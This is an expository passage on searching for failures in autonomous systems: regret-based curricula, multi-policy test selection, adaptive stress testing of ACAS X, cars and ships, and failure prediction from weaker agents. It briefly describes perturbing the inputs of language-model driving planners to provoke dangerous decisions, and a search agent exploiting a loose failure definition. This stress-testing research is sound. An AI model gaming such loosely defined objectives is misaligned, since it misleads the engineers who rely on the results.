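A generator that maximises regret can also get stuck on cases that can teach the agent nothing more. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but require opposite turns. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for failing. The agent can only guess, so it averages 0, while an agent that knew which maze it was in would always get 1. The regret therefore stays at 1 however long the agent trains. Ordinary mazes in the same experiment give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, so their regret can't exceed 0.9, even for an agent that hasn't yet learned to solve them. In theory, the generator ends up choosing each T-maze half the time and never an ordinary one.

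Beukman and colleagues fix this in stages. Once the agent can do no better on the highest-regret mazes, they keep its behaviour unchanged in the situations that arise there. They then look for the highest regret among the remaining mazes and repeat the process. In their experiments, agents kept improving where ordinary regret-based training had stalled.

The search for test cases can get stuck in the same way that learning can stall, even when the system under test is frozen. For example, in one case a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van steps out. In another, which looks the same to the car until the last second, nobody is behind the van. A reference system that has practised on the first case slows down and passes. The tested car must treat both cases alike, so it either crawls past every parked van or sometimes hits someone, and its regret stays high. The search can therefore keep returning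 copies of this case, but even ten thousand of them won't help to answer the serious question of whether a car should slow down for every parked van.

### Are hard cases hard for other systems?

A suite is worth keeping only if its cases remain informative for systems other than the one that produced them. In *Scenario Co-Evolution for Reinforcement Learning on a Grid World Smart Factory Domain*, Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues (2019) made an early claim that their generated cases do. Their agent moves items between five workstations on a 7-by-8 grid. An evolutionary algorithm places four obstacles where they hinder the agent most, the agent trains on those layouts, and the algorithm then looks for harder ones. The researchers excluded layouts that no agent could solve, such as those with a walled-in workstation.

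They then gave the 100 hardest layouts to a second agent, which had trained only on random ones. It did far worse on these than on 100 random layouts, and many of its scores were negative, which meant it had not completed the task. Gabor and colleagues concluded that the evolved layouts were challenging in general, not just for the agent they had evolved with. *The Scenario Coevolution Paradigm* (2020) extended the idea to software development as a whole, treating the system and its tests as opponents that improve together. But the evidence for the claim about testing was a single comparison in one small world with no randomness.

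Betten and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), takes candidate cases from any generator and keeps those that are difficult, solvable and different from one another. It uses m trained policies as reference systems and gives a candidate x the score

difficulty(x) = s(x) × (number of policies that fail x) / m

Here s(x) is 1 if at least one policy passes and 0 if none does. With five policies, a case that four of them fail scores 0.8, and a case that all five fail scores 0 because no policy has shown that it can be solved. Adding policies makes the scale finer and raises the maximum score, but the gains shrink quickly. A sixth policy raises the maximum from 0.80 to 0.83, and a sixteenth raises it by less than 0.005. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of policies.

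Selecting cases by score alone would tend to fill the suite with near-duplicates. Li and colleagues describe one driving-test tool whose 52 accidents covered only four distinct situations, with the other 48 differing only in details that should not have affected the car. To prevent this, MPTCS keeps a diversity archive, a grid whose axes measure how differently the policies approach a case and how confident they are at the start about what to do. Each cell holds only the hardest case found for it, so a new candidate can replace only a case of the same kind.

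The experiments used small versions of four Atari games. For each game, the researchers trained more than 100 policies and divided the best into two groups of similar strength, one to select the test cases and one to check whether those cases were also hard for other policies. Each test case was a saved moment in the game and a number that fixed all later randomness, and a policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. For comparison, the researchers built suites from cases that a single policy had failed and at least one other had passed.

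The MPTCS suites produced more failures than the single-policy suites in every game when tested on the 20 policies in the second group. The failure rate was about 6 to 23 percentage points higher when the generator itself searched for cases that many policies failed, and 5 to 17 points higher when the candidates came from MDPFuzz, an existing tool that looks for failures of one policy.

The results for cases bred against a single policy also qualify the claim of Gabor and colleagues. On average, these cases defeated about 88% of the other policies in Space Invaders but only about 25% in Breakout. How well one agent's failures carry over to others therefore depends heavily on the task, and a tester would have to measure it each time.

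The archive increased variety most in Space Invaders, where it led to 30.9 distinct game situations per case, against 2.3 for the 2,500 highest-scoring cases. Variety also rose in Asterix and Seaquest but fell slightly in Breakout, the simplest game. The 20 policies failed 95% of the highest-scoring cases in Asterix, and a single policy accounted for 91% of the passes, so a suite of those cases mostly measures whether a new agent shares that policy's particular skills.

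These results support the method for closely related systems. The policies in both groups came from the same training program, so they probably share behaviors and weaknesses that an agent built in another way would not have. The ten-step limit also restricts the test to moments when the agent is already close to losing, but a car's mistake may come much earlier, when it sets its speed approaching a crosswalk.

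### Solvable by whom?

The most important objection to MPTCS is that it discards some useful tests. A case that every reference policy fails scores 0, the same as a case that every policy passes. Some of the cases that every policy fails are impossible, but others are solvable, and these may be the only tests hard enough to reveal anything about a system that is better than all its predecessors. The problem is worst when the reference policies share a weakness, because the filter then removes the cases that would have exposed it.

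In Space Invaders, 49% of the candidates from one generator and 38% of those from the other were passed by at least one policy, so the filter rejected more than half. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rejected candidates were unsolvable, since the policies were strong players. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how many were.

The filter can also wrongly admit a case, because a reference system may pass by luck. Suppose systems can pass a case only by guessing, and each of fifteen reference systems independently has a 10% chance of guessing right. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%. If exactly one does, the case gets the highest possible score, 14/15. Adding more reference systems makes a lucky pass more likely. A tester can catch many lucky passes by making small changes to the case and rerunning the system that passed.

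Li and colleagues explain why testers should nevertheless insist on solvable cases. They distinguish false rejection, where a good system fails in a situation it could not have handled, from false acceptance, where a system passes without doing anything to deserve it. To avoid both errors, a test should be as critical as possible while a safe response still exists.

False acceptance is easy to overlook because it looks like success. If two vehicles approach the same merge point at equal speeds and can conflict only within 5 metres of it, they will collide only if their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. A car that ignores other traffic will pass every other version of the test. Li and colleagues therefore call a case irrelevant if the car can pass without changing its speed. The first crosswalk run is irrelevant by this rule, because the car would have passed without braking,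 so the pedestrian in the four levels has to stop in the lane.

For false rejection, they collected counts from earlier studies of driving-test tools. AV-Fuzzer produced 192 accidents in simulation, and a manual review attributed 151 of them to the other vehicles. A method that placed vehicles at random and drove them at constant speed produced 1,109 accidents, all of them the fault of the other vehicles. For methods that used reinforcement learning to control the surrounding traffic, the share not attributable to the tested car was only 6% to 37%. A regulator who only counted crashes would therefore reach very different verdicts on the same car depending on the tool.

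Blame and solvability are separate questions, however. A driver who runs a stop sign is at fault, but the other car might still have avoided the crash by reacting quickly. Under the EU rules, a case where a pedestrian steps out is judged by how much time the car has left to react, regardless of who is to blame. If testers delete every accident that someone else caused, they will also delete some failures that the public would care about.

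In simple situations the tester can calculate solvability without reference systems. Li and colleagues do this for a car that wants to merge or cross ahead of a vehicle with priority. They use the car's stopping distance from a given speed, the time it takes to reach the conflict point if it accelerates, and its speed when it gets there. Going first is safe if the car gets there before the other vehicle and can still stop behind any traffic ahead. For example, if the car needs 4 seconds and the other vehicle approaches at the speed limit of 50 km/h, going first is safe only when that vehicle is at least 56 metres away. If the vehicle is closer, the car must wait, provided it still has room to stop. The best test cases use distances just above and just below this threshold.

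When Li and colleagues tested eight open driving systems around such boundaries, all eight made unsafe decisions in at least one of four road situations. The worst result was Transfuser's at intersections with yield signs, where it made unsafe decisions in 71.5% of test cases. The systems typically overestimated their ability to get through before the other vehicle arrived. All these failures count against the driving systems because a safe alternative was available each time.

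The method also defines difficulty without relying on a reference system. One case is harder than another if every response that is safe in the first is also safe in the second, but not the other way round. For example, any braking that saves a pedestrian at 20 metres also saves one at 30 metres under the same conditions. The rule can't rank two cases if each allows a safe response that would fail in the other, as may be true of 20 metres on a dry road and 30 metres on ice.

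The calculation covers only a conflict with a single vehicle, and its result depends on the abilities the tester assumes the car has. For example, the 10-metre crosswalk case needs 8.7 m/s² of braking, which is more than the EU formula assumes but within reach of some cars on dry asphalt. Li and colleagues also restrict their framework to normal operation, in which other road users obey the law and there are no temporary construction sites. It therefore doesn't cover a construction closure like the one Waymo's cars entered near Burlingame. Li and colleagues say that conditions outside normal operation need other testing techniques.

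A tester can combine the two approaches by leaving open whether a case that nobody has passed is solvable. The tester removes a case if a calculation shows that no response would work, and keeps it if a reference system passes reliably. The remaining cases can be set aside until a stronger system, a slow planning program with full information about the simulation, or a human driver has tried them. A failure on one of those cases should be recorded but not counted against the system under test.

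### When a harder pass does not cover the easier cases

Moving up a level makes sense only if the levels are really ordered by difficulty. Gabor and colleagues relied on such an order in training. They reasoned that an agent that can solve hard scenarios can presumably solve easy ones too, so it does not need to train on the easy ones. They called this the "exam effect". Their agent improved on random layouts after training on hard ones.

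The driving systems that Li and colleagues tested often broke this rule. Each of the four systems built as a single neural network passed some cases but failed easier versions, in which the other vehicles were farther away. Each system did this in one or two of the four road situations, and these failures made up 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases. Only one of the four systems built from separate modules did this, in 3.9% of its lane-change cases. In earlier tests, some systems passed a case and then failed it when the testers rotated the whole scene on the map without changing any distance or speed.

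This weakens any rule for advancing. If a car fails 4% of the cases at some level, it still has a 29% chance of passing 30 runs in a row there, and success at the next level would seem to confirm that the lower one was fine. Starting in the middle is riskier still, because the tester might never run the easier levels. A sensible curriculum keeps using some of its runs to test levels that the car has already passed, especially for end-to-end neural networks, although this reduces the savings that made the ordering attractive.

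Scores on adaptive levels also can't be compared directly, as scores on a fixed suite can. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents write computer-checked proofs and face a benchmark that becomes harder as they improve. The benchmark's difficulty coefficient rose from 1.00 to 3.17, so the raw scores of early and late agents meant different things. The researchers therefore also ran high-scoring agents on a fixed set of problems that was not used for selection. The first agent solved 12.7% of these problems and one from generation 15 solved 45.1%, but one from generation 9 solved only 11.9%. *COvolve* (2026), in which language models write both the agents and their environments, similarly tested agents in standard environments they had not met before, including a town in a driving simulator. For the crosswalk, the equivalent is to save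 a sample of cases from every level and run all of them, unchanged, on each new version of the car.

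## Adaptive stress testing: the search for the most likely failure

A curriculum changes the starting situation from one test case to the next. Adaptive stress testing (AST) usually keeps the starting situation fixed and searches over what happens next, such as how a pedestrian moves, what the sensors misread or when another pilot turns. If the search works, it finds the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail from that start.

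### Scoring a run

The tester first needs a disturbance model, a rule that gives the probability of each disturbance in each state of the simulation. At the crosswalk, a pedestrian who is walking steadily would have a high probability of carrying on and a very low one of breaking into a run. Write p(x | s) for the probability of disturbance x in state s. Lee and colleagues, who developed AST to test aircraft software, state the problem for a run of n steps as:

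maximise p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), on condition that the run ends in failure

A reinforcement-learning agent does the searching. Because such an agent learns from the sum of its rewards, the researchers turn the product into a sum. The agent receives:

- log p(x | s) at every step before the end
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing

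The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm. Runs that fail all earn the same bonus, so the sum ranks them in the same order as the product would. (Lee and colleagues credit this step to the convexity of the logarithm, which is a slip. The logarithm is concave, and the step works because it is increasing.)

Three short runs show how the scoring works.

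| Run | Ending | Step probabilities | Product | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Failure | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| B | Failure | 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 | 0.0081 | −4.82 |
| C | Miss by 2 metres | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.32 |

A is the more likely failure, even though B begins with two ordinary steps, because B's last step is so rare. Without the bonus, C would score higher than both, with a total of −0.32 − 2 = −2.32, and the agent would learn to produce ordinary runs without failures. A bonus of 100 puts A and B far ahead of C without changing the order of A and B.

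Even a bonus of 100 is too small for longer runs. The log-probabilities of fifty steps with a probability of 0.1 each add up to −115, so a failure that needed all fifty would again score lower than C. The bonus has to outweigh the improbability of any failure that the tester still wants to find. Only the difference between the rewards for failing and not failing matters, so a tester can instead set the bonus to zero and make the penalty for not failing very large. In their crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues gave a run without a collision a penalty of 10,000, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end.

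### Tree search with random seeds

The original search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far and spends most of its runs on the promising branches. Lee and colleagues adapted it to simulators whose internal state the tester can't see.

A simulator gets its chance events from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a stream of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same stream. In this version of AST, the agent picks a seed at every step, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model.

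1. Reset the simulator to the starting situation.
2. At each point in the tree, choose a seed. The number of different seeds allowed at a point grows with the number of visits, and with the settings of the aircraft study 100 visits allow about 25. If there is room for another seed, draw one at random. Otherwise take the known seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the average reward that followed when earlier runs used this seed here, N is the number of visits to the point, n is the number of times the seed was used, and c sets how much the search explores.
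3. When the run reaches a point that is not in the tree, add it, then play out the rest of the run with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards and update Q for every seed chosen inside the tree.
5. If the total is the best so far, save the list of seeds. Then start again.

The square root is large for seeds that the search has rarely tried, so the search occasionally returns to them instead of settling on the first promising branch.

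Tree search normally needs to recognise a state to return to it. Here the list of seeds identifies the state, because resetting the simulator and replaying the list always leads back to it. The system under test can therefore remain a black box. The simulator only has to accept a seed and, after each step, return the probability of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance.

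The method requires all the randomness in the simulator to come from the generator. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so if seed 41 makes the pedestrian hesitate, seed 42 may make her run. The search therefore can't make small adjustments to a good disturbance and has to draw a new one.

### Near misses in the air

The aircraft study tested a prototype of ACAS X, which monitors the surrounding airspace and gives pilots instructions to climb, descend or level off, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS, and supplied both as compiled programs whose internal state was hidden.

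In the simulation, pilots follow the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. Until then, they fly as they had intended. The search controls these intended manoeuvres, and a statistical model built from American radar data gives the probability of each. A failure is a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically).

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, and found near collisions in 18. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 runs for each, they found near collisions in 25. They also compared the tree search with plain random sampling on two-aircraft encounters, giving each method the same computing time on a laptop. The tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while plain sampling found none at any time limit they tried.

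The 18% is the share of encounters in which the search found a near collision, not the rate at which the system fails in flight. The researchers drew the starting positions from a distribution of encounters that were likely to end in a near collision, and then made up to 2,000 attempts to bring one about. In the three-aircraft encounters, they spaced the aircraft evenly around a circle and pointed them all at the centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. A later prototype had an estimated near-collision probability of about 1 in 5,700 per encounter over nearly six million simulated encounters, and most flights never get into an encounter. The search found no near collision in the other 82 encounters, either because none was possible or because the search missed it.

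Many of the failures involved bad timing. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. When the pilot began to climb as instructed, the aircraft was already below the other one, and the software reversed its instruction too late. In other cases a pilot did the opposite of the instruction for five seconds before obeying, or flew level until the aircraft were about to pass and then suddenly moved towards the other one's altitude. The researchers judged these cases extremely rare.

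The three-aircraft searches exposed a fault in the design. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one aircraft in each pair to climb and the other to descend. Three aircraft form three pairs. Usually one aircraft is told to climb in both of its pairs, another is told to descend in both, and the third gets conflicting messages, so it stays level while the others go around it. But the assignments can also form a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that all three aircraft get conflicting messages. When this happened in the searches, the software gave all three the same instruction, and they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation.

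The developers told Lee and colleagues that they already knew of this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it. The search had therefore found a real but known design fault without any hint about coordination. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the development team, and the results became part of the case for certifying ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

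### Failures that the old system avoids

A developer replacing one system with another often wants to know which situations the new one handles worse. The developer could run AST on the new system and replay its failures on the old one, but this is inefficient because the search ignores the old system's behaviour. Lee and colleagues therefore built a differential version that runs two simulators side by side, one with each system, and feeds both the same seeds. The agent earns the bonus if the new system fails and loses the same amount if the old one does. The two miss distances also enter the reward with opposite signs, so the search pushes the aircraft together in the new system's simulator and keeps them apart in the old system's.

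They ran this search from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best paths from each, 27,000 in all. With a later ACAS X prototype as the system under test and TCAS as the baseline, 28 paths contained a near collision, compared with 39 when the roles were reversed. The researchers found it reassuring that random sampling also favoured ACAS X.

Several failure paths from the same starting situation may be nearly identical, so the number of starting situations is more informative than the number of failures. The 28 failures came from 10 starting situations and the 39 came from 22. These numbers still depend on how well the search worked in each direction, and they don't measure how much safer one system is in service.

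The individual failures are probably more useful to a developer. In one that affected only ACAS X, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. Both pilots received instructions to level off but couldn't respond in time. After the aircraft crossed in altitude, the software strengthened its earlier advice in the same direction, which now brought them closer together. Lee and colleagues attribute such failures to ACAS X's late alerts. Alerting late is also part of its appeal, since it alerted 52% fewer aircraft than TCAS on one large dataset. In a typical TCAS failure, the instructions arrived just as two aircraft crossed in altitude. The software then reversed the instructions, and the aircraft crossed twice more before the near collision.

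Differential testing, much like the regret score, helps exclude unsolvable situations, because any situation that TCAS gets through must be solvable. But the same seed produces the same disturbance only while the two systems behave alike. Once they give different instructions, the aircraft are in different states, so the seeds may produce different manoeuvres and TCAS may have faced an easier encounter.

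### From pilots to pedestrians

Koren and colleagues applied AST to cars, using the crosswalk example, and tried deep reinforcement learning in place of tree search. The neural network outputs an average disturbance and a spread, and the program uses these to draw the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors. Training can therefore adjust a disturbance gradually, which is impossible with seeds.

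| Crosswalk | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 metres from the lane's centre | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, 4 metres away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million |

The researchers concluded that deep reinforcement learning needs less than 1% of the steps that tree search does. That is true of the first and third rows, but in the second it needed 43%. The tree-search figures are also single-run averages multiplied by 100, to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in the result. In the second row, one tree search took about 18,500 steps on average to find a collision, far fewer than it took to train the network.

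The evidence that the network finds more likely failures is stronger. In all three versions, it found a collision that scored as more likely than the one tree search found. Tree search could never reduce the sensor errors to exactly zero, and small errors added up over the run. With two pedestrians, a single seed determined the movements of both, so tree search couldn't improve one path without changing the other.

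Deep reinforcement learning at first needed access to the simulation's state, so the method no longer treated the simulator entirely as a black box. The network also had to be retrained for every starting situation. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) addressed both problems with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of its earlier actions. The network receives the starting situation and its previous action, and doesn't need the simulator's state. Training varies five quantities between runs, including the car's distance from the crosswalk (about 26 to 44 metres) and the pedestrian's speed (up to 2 metres per second). Ten values for each quantity would make 100,000 starting situations, far too many to train a separate network for each.

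### Go-Explore and the missing distance hint

All these searches had some measure of how close a run came to failure. Many failures have no obvious measure. A car's distance from a pedestrian is easy to measure, but how close it came to misunderstanding a police officer's signal is much harder to measure.

Without such a hint, the rest of the reward can steer the agent away from failures. The agent earns more at every step by choosing likely disturbances, but a well-developed system fails only after a series of unlikely ones. Koren and Kochenderfer point out that the agent may then learn to choose only likely disturbances and never find a failure. To address this, they used Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player must complete many steps before earning any points.

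Go-Explore keeps an archive of points reached in earlier runs. It picks one, returns to it by replaying the recorded disturbances, and tries random disturbances from there. It updates the archive when it reaches a new point, or reaches a known one with a better score or in fewer steps. It favours starting points that it has rarely visited or that have led to high rewards. The researchers identified each point by its step number and a rounded version of the latest disturbance, so that they could keep the simulator a black box.

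They compared the methods on a different set of three crosswalk versions, each with one pedestrian. The pedestrian starts 4 metres from the centre of the lane in the easy version and 6 metres away in the medium and hard ones. Each method had 100 rounds of search.

| Version | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with a distance hint | Found failures, the likeliest of the three | Found failures | Found failures, the least likely of the three |
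| Medium, no hint | None | Found failures, likelier than Go-Explore's | Found failures |
| Hard, no hint, twice as many steps | None | None | Found failures |

Go-Explore is therefore good at finding failures but poor at finding likely ones. A second training phase, called the backward algorithm, made every failure in the study more likely.

The medium and hard versions differ only in the length of the time step, and this difference made tree search fail. A tester who relied on deep reinforcement learning alone would have found no failures in either version, although this driving program is known to be unsafe. An AST search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the tester knows that the same search can find failures of similar difficulty.

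### Ships, trucks and language models

Researchers have since applied AST beyond aircraft and cars. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) mentions work on electric ferries, and *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (2026), a roadmap for adaptable spacecraft, recommends AST for finding dangerous scenarios. The most detailed recent study is about ships.

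Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a ship with an automatic collision-avoidance system. The agent controlled two other ships. In earlier work, an agent adjusted the other ship's movements at short, regular intervals, which often made that ship steer jerkily or chase its target. Sitorus and colleagues instead let the agent set up to five waypoints per ship, each leading onwards to the ship's destination with a limit on the change of direction. They also rewarded small changes of course over large ones.

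After 10 million training steps, the agent caused collisions in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on. This result doesn't establish how well it would do in new situations. In four more training runs, it caused collisions in 64 to 69 situations, so the first result was probably not luck. In some of the remaining situations, a collision was physically impossible because the other ships were too slow or too far away.

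The researchers then changed the avoidance system so that the ship turned to port instead of starboard. The same agent now caused only 19 collisions, but after another 10 million steps of training on both versions, it caused 55. Most of the drop from 68 to 19 therefore came from the agent's unfamiliarity with the new system, but a company that tested its new software with the old agent might have concluded that the change had made the ship much safer. Saved test cases have the same weakness when a new version moves the failure instead of removing it, so AST has to search again, and often train again, for each version.

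It is also unclear in what sense these collisions are likely. The researchers chose the curve that represents the preference for smooth steering without fitting it to records of how ships behave. The agent also earns a reward for steering towards an interception, which speeds up the search but conflicts with the aim of finding the collision that ordinary traffic would be most likely to cause.

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) leaves likelihood out of its search. It tests small language models as drivers on a simulated highway. The search freezes the traffic at one moment and changes the description the model receives, for example by removing the speeds of other cars, adding sensor noise, reordering the details or asking for a more aggressive driving style. It gives the model each version several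 times and looks for changes that make the model's decisions inconsistent or dangerous.

There are 240 possible combinations of changes for each scene. Testing them all on 20 scenes, with five answers to each combination, would take 24,000 answers, which the researchers say can cost more than $100. The search mainly saves money here, whereas in the aircraft study it reached failures that sampling did not find. The search's reward treats the loss of any sensor as equally likely. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for rare sensor failures, since without it the search ignores how often the damaging changes it finds would occur.

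### How good is "most likely"?

AST counts a failure as realistic if the disturbance model gives it a high probability, so its results depend on how accurate that model is. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies AST to automated trucks that misjudge the position of the nearest vehicle. Its method takes the probability of each pattern of sensor errors as given, so the search can't show whether those probabilities are wrong.

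Small mistakes in the model can change which failure the search returns. In the example with three runs, it returns A as the most likely failure. But if the true probability of B's rare last step is 0.05 instead of 0.01, B's product rises to 0.0405, twice that of A, and the search has returned the wrong failure.

Larger mistakes arise when disturbances depend on one another, because Lee and colleagues assume that they are independent from one step to the next, given the state of the simulation. Suppose a camera has a 10% chance of missing a pedestrian in each tenth of a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing her for a full second is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if the camera misses her because her coat is dark, one miss makes the next almost certain, and the true chance is close to 10%. AST would rank this failure far too low, even though it is one of the more likely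 ways for a real car to hit somebody.

The aircraft study contains a mistake in the other direction. Lee and colleagues say that sudden dives towards another aircraft are even rarer than their model predicts, because ACAS X warns pilots about nearby traffic before it gives any instructions, and the simulation left out these warnings. More generally, the study's scores are probability densities, which can help to rank runs from the same start but are not the chances of anything happening. The highest score among the encounters it describes, 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, is for one in which an aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, which the researchers call very rare in practice. For another encounter, they doubt whether aircraft could get into the starting positions at all. AST scores only what happens after the start, so an impossible start does not lower the score.

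For cars, the crosswalk studies used the Mahalanobis distance instead of the exact likelihood. This distance measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from the average, and using it can rank failures in the wrong order. Under a normal distribution, a run with one disturbance of three standard deviations and two average ones is about 20 times less likely than a run with three disturbances of one standard deviation each. Yet the reward in the first crosswalk study gives the less likely run a smaller penalty, 1.39 against 2.08, and the later version scores the two runs equally.

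Sometimes nobody can write a reasonable disturbance model. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tested a highway driver surrounded by eight cars that could each change lane left or right, accelerate, brake or carry on. There are 390,625 combinations at every step, and what one driver does depends on the others. The researchers replaced likelihood with a network trained on human judgements of which moments were dangerous, and relied on it less when it was unsure. In one of their two set-ups, the median share of unsafe moments in the failures rose from 21% to 32%, as judged by a separate set of safety rules. Failures with more unsafe driving may well be more informative to an engineer, but they are no longer the most likely failures.

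Even with a perfect model, the most likely single failure may not belong to the most likely type of failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that every other failure is at most as likely, and describe this as a bound on the likelihood of failures. The bound applies to each run separately, and the total can be much larger. If run B has ten variants, each with a probability of 0.0081, that way of failing has a total probability of 0.081, four times that of run A, so an engineer who fixed only A would have fixed the smaller problem. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tries to avoid this by training a generator to reproduce the whole range of sensor errors that lead to crashes. In the best case, about 21% of its samples caused a crash. Covering the rarer types of failure lowers that percentage,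 which is acceptable if the aim is to learn how many different problems there are.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer call AST "not a silver bullet", because it needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and may find one failure when a more likely one exists. The aircraft study suggests a sensible way to use it despite these limits. The researchers sorted the failures by hand, discussed them with the system's developers, and judged which ones mattered. The coordination fault was worth fixing even if its score was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

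### Failures outside the definition

The tester also has to define failure before the search begins, and the agent will exploit a loose definition. Koren and colleagues counted any collision as a failure. In two of their three crosswalk versions, the search produced a pedestrian who walked into the car, which did not show the designers how to improve the car. The collision revealed the car's real defect, that it ignored people at the curb, only in the version with the pedestrian 4 metres away. They proposed counting only collisions for which the car is responsible. That requires a formal rule for blame, and, as with solvability, a strict rule would also discard crashes that a better driver could have prevented.

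The reward also doesn't measure severity. Once a run fails, the reward depends only on how likely the failure is, so the search will return a gentle scrape rather than a slightly less likely fatal crash. A tester can correct this by setting a minimum impact speed, but then has to decide in advance which crashes to ignore.

A narrow definition can also make a bad repair look good. ACAS X could prevent some of the near collisions by warning pilots earlier and more often. The search would record this as an improvement because it counts only near collisions, even though pilots would have to deal with more false alarms. Lee and colleagues recognise that the designers have to balance preventing near collisions against limiting false alarms.

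The most serious gap in AST is that it searches only for failures someone has defined. The Waymo cars that entered the construction closure near Burlingame, where the company says nobody was hurt, could well have passed an AST search for collisions. If the definition of failure had included entering a closed lane, the same search could have looked for the most likely way for that to happen, but someone would have had to think of closed lanes first. Some newer methods, mostly for language models, vary the kind of failure as well as the way it is produced.

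## Using easy failures to find rare ones

A search can only learn from failures if it finds some, and a well-trained system produces very few. The simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell so rarely that random testing could not find enough falls to learn where the agent was weak. The usual methods for rare events move gradually towards worse outcomes, but they did not suit this case because each episode either ended in a fall or did not, with no score for a near miss.

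Two groups of researchers responded by collecting failures where they are easier to find. Uesato and colleagues collected them from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, and Koren and colleagues, in their 2021 study, from a cruder simulator. Both methods rely on the proposal's third premise, that easy failures resemble rare ones.

### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues call their method a continuation approach. While the agent trains, the developer records each episode's starting situation, the stage of training and whether the agent failed. A neural network learns from these records to predict the probability of failure from a given starting situation. The tester then draws a batch of starting situations at random, runs the finished agent only in the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats with new batches until the agent fails. Drawing new batches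 limits the damage if the predictor is badly wrong about one situation.

They tried this on five agents in each of two simulations. In the first, a car drove around tracks of varying shape and failed if it hit a wall. Random testing took a median of 1,000 episodes to find a failure, and testing with the predictor took 5. In the second, the humanoid started with its joints in varying positions, and the median fell from 110,000 episodes to 33. The saving in time was smaller because the predictor needs training. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours, while the new method took 70 minutes to train the predictor and 6 minutes to search, making it about 61 times faster rather than 3,100 times.

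The researchers also tried rerunning the starts that had caused failures during training. Finding a failure this way took a median of 10,000 episodes for the humanoid, and one of the five agents didn't fall from any of the old starts. In the driving simulation, fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that could come up in ordinary testing, and the finished agents passed them all. An agent can evidently learn to handle the exact cases it once failed and still fail similar ones. The predictor helps because it generalises from the old cases to new ones.

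### When the ranking carries over

Uesato and colleagues use a toy model to explain why this works. Suppose the probability of failure is a product:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here x is the starting situation and θ is the version of the agent. The factor g measures how hard the situation is, and h measures how prone the version is to failure. Suppose an early version fails in 5% of runs and is 1,000 times as failure-prone as the final one. If the predictor needs 100 failures to learn g, the early version produces them in about 2,000 runs, while the final version would take about 2 million. The predictor will still have a poor estimate of h for the final version, because it was trained on hardly any of that version's failures. This does not harm the search, because an error in h multiplies all of that version's scores by the same number and so leaves the ranking of situations unchanged.

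Some invented failure rates for a driving program show where the model holds and where it breaks.

| Pedestrian | Early version | Final version, model holds | Final version, model breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wears dark clothes | 20% | 0.02% | 0 |
| Steps out from behind a van | 2% | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| Pushes a bicycle | 0 | 0 | 0.02% |

If the model holds, every rate drops to a thousandth of its old value, and dark clothes remain the best place to look. In the last column, the developers have fixed the problem with dark clothes, but a new fault has appeared with bicycles. A tester who followed the predictor would keep trying dark clothes, where the final version never fails.

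The product form rules out the last column by assumption. If g(x) is zero, no version ever fails in situation x, so a new version cannot introduce a new kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues accept that the form doesn't hold exactly in practice. A neural network can learn some departures from it, given enough data, but they say the approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like its predecessors' failures.

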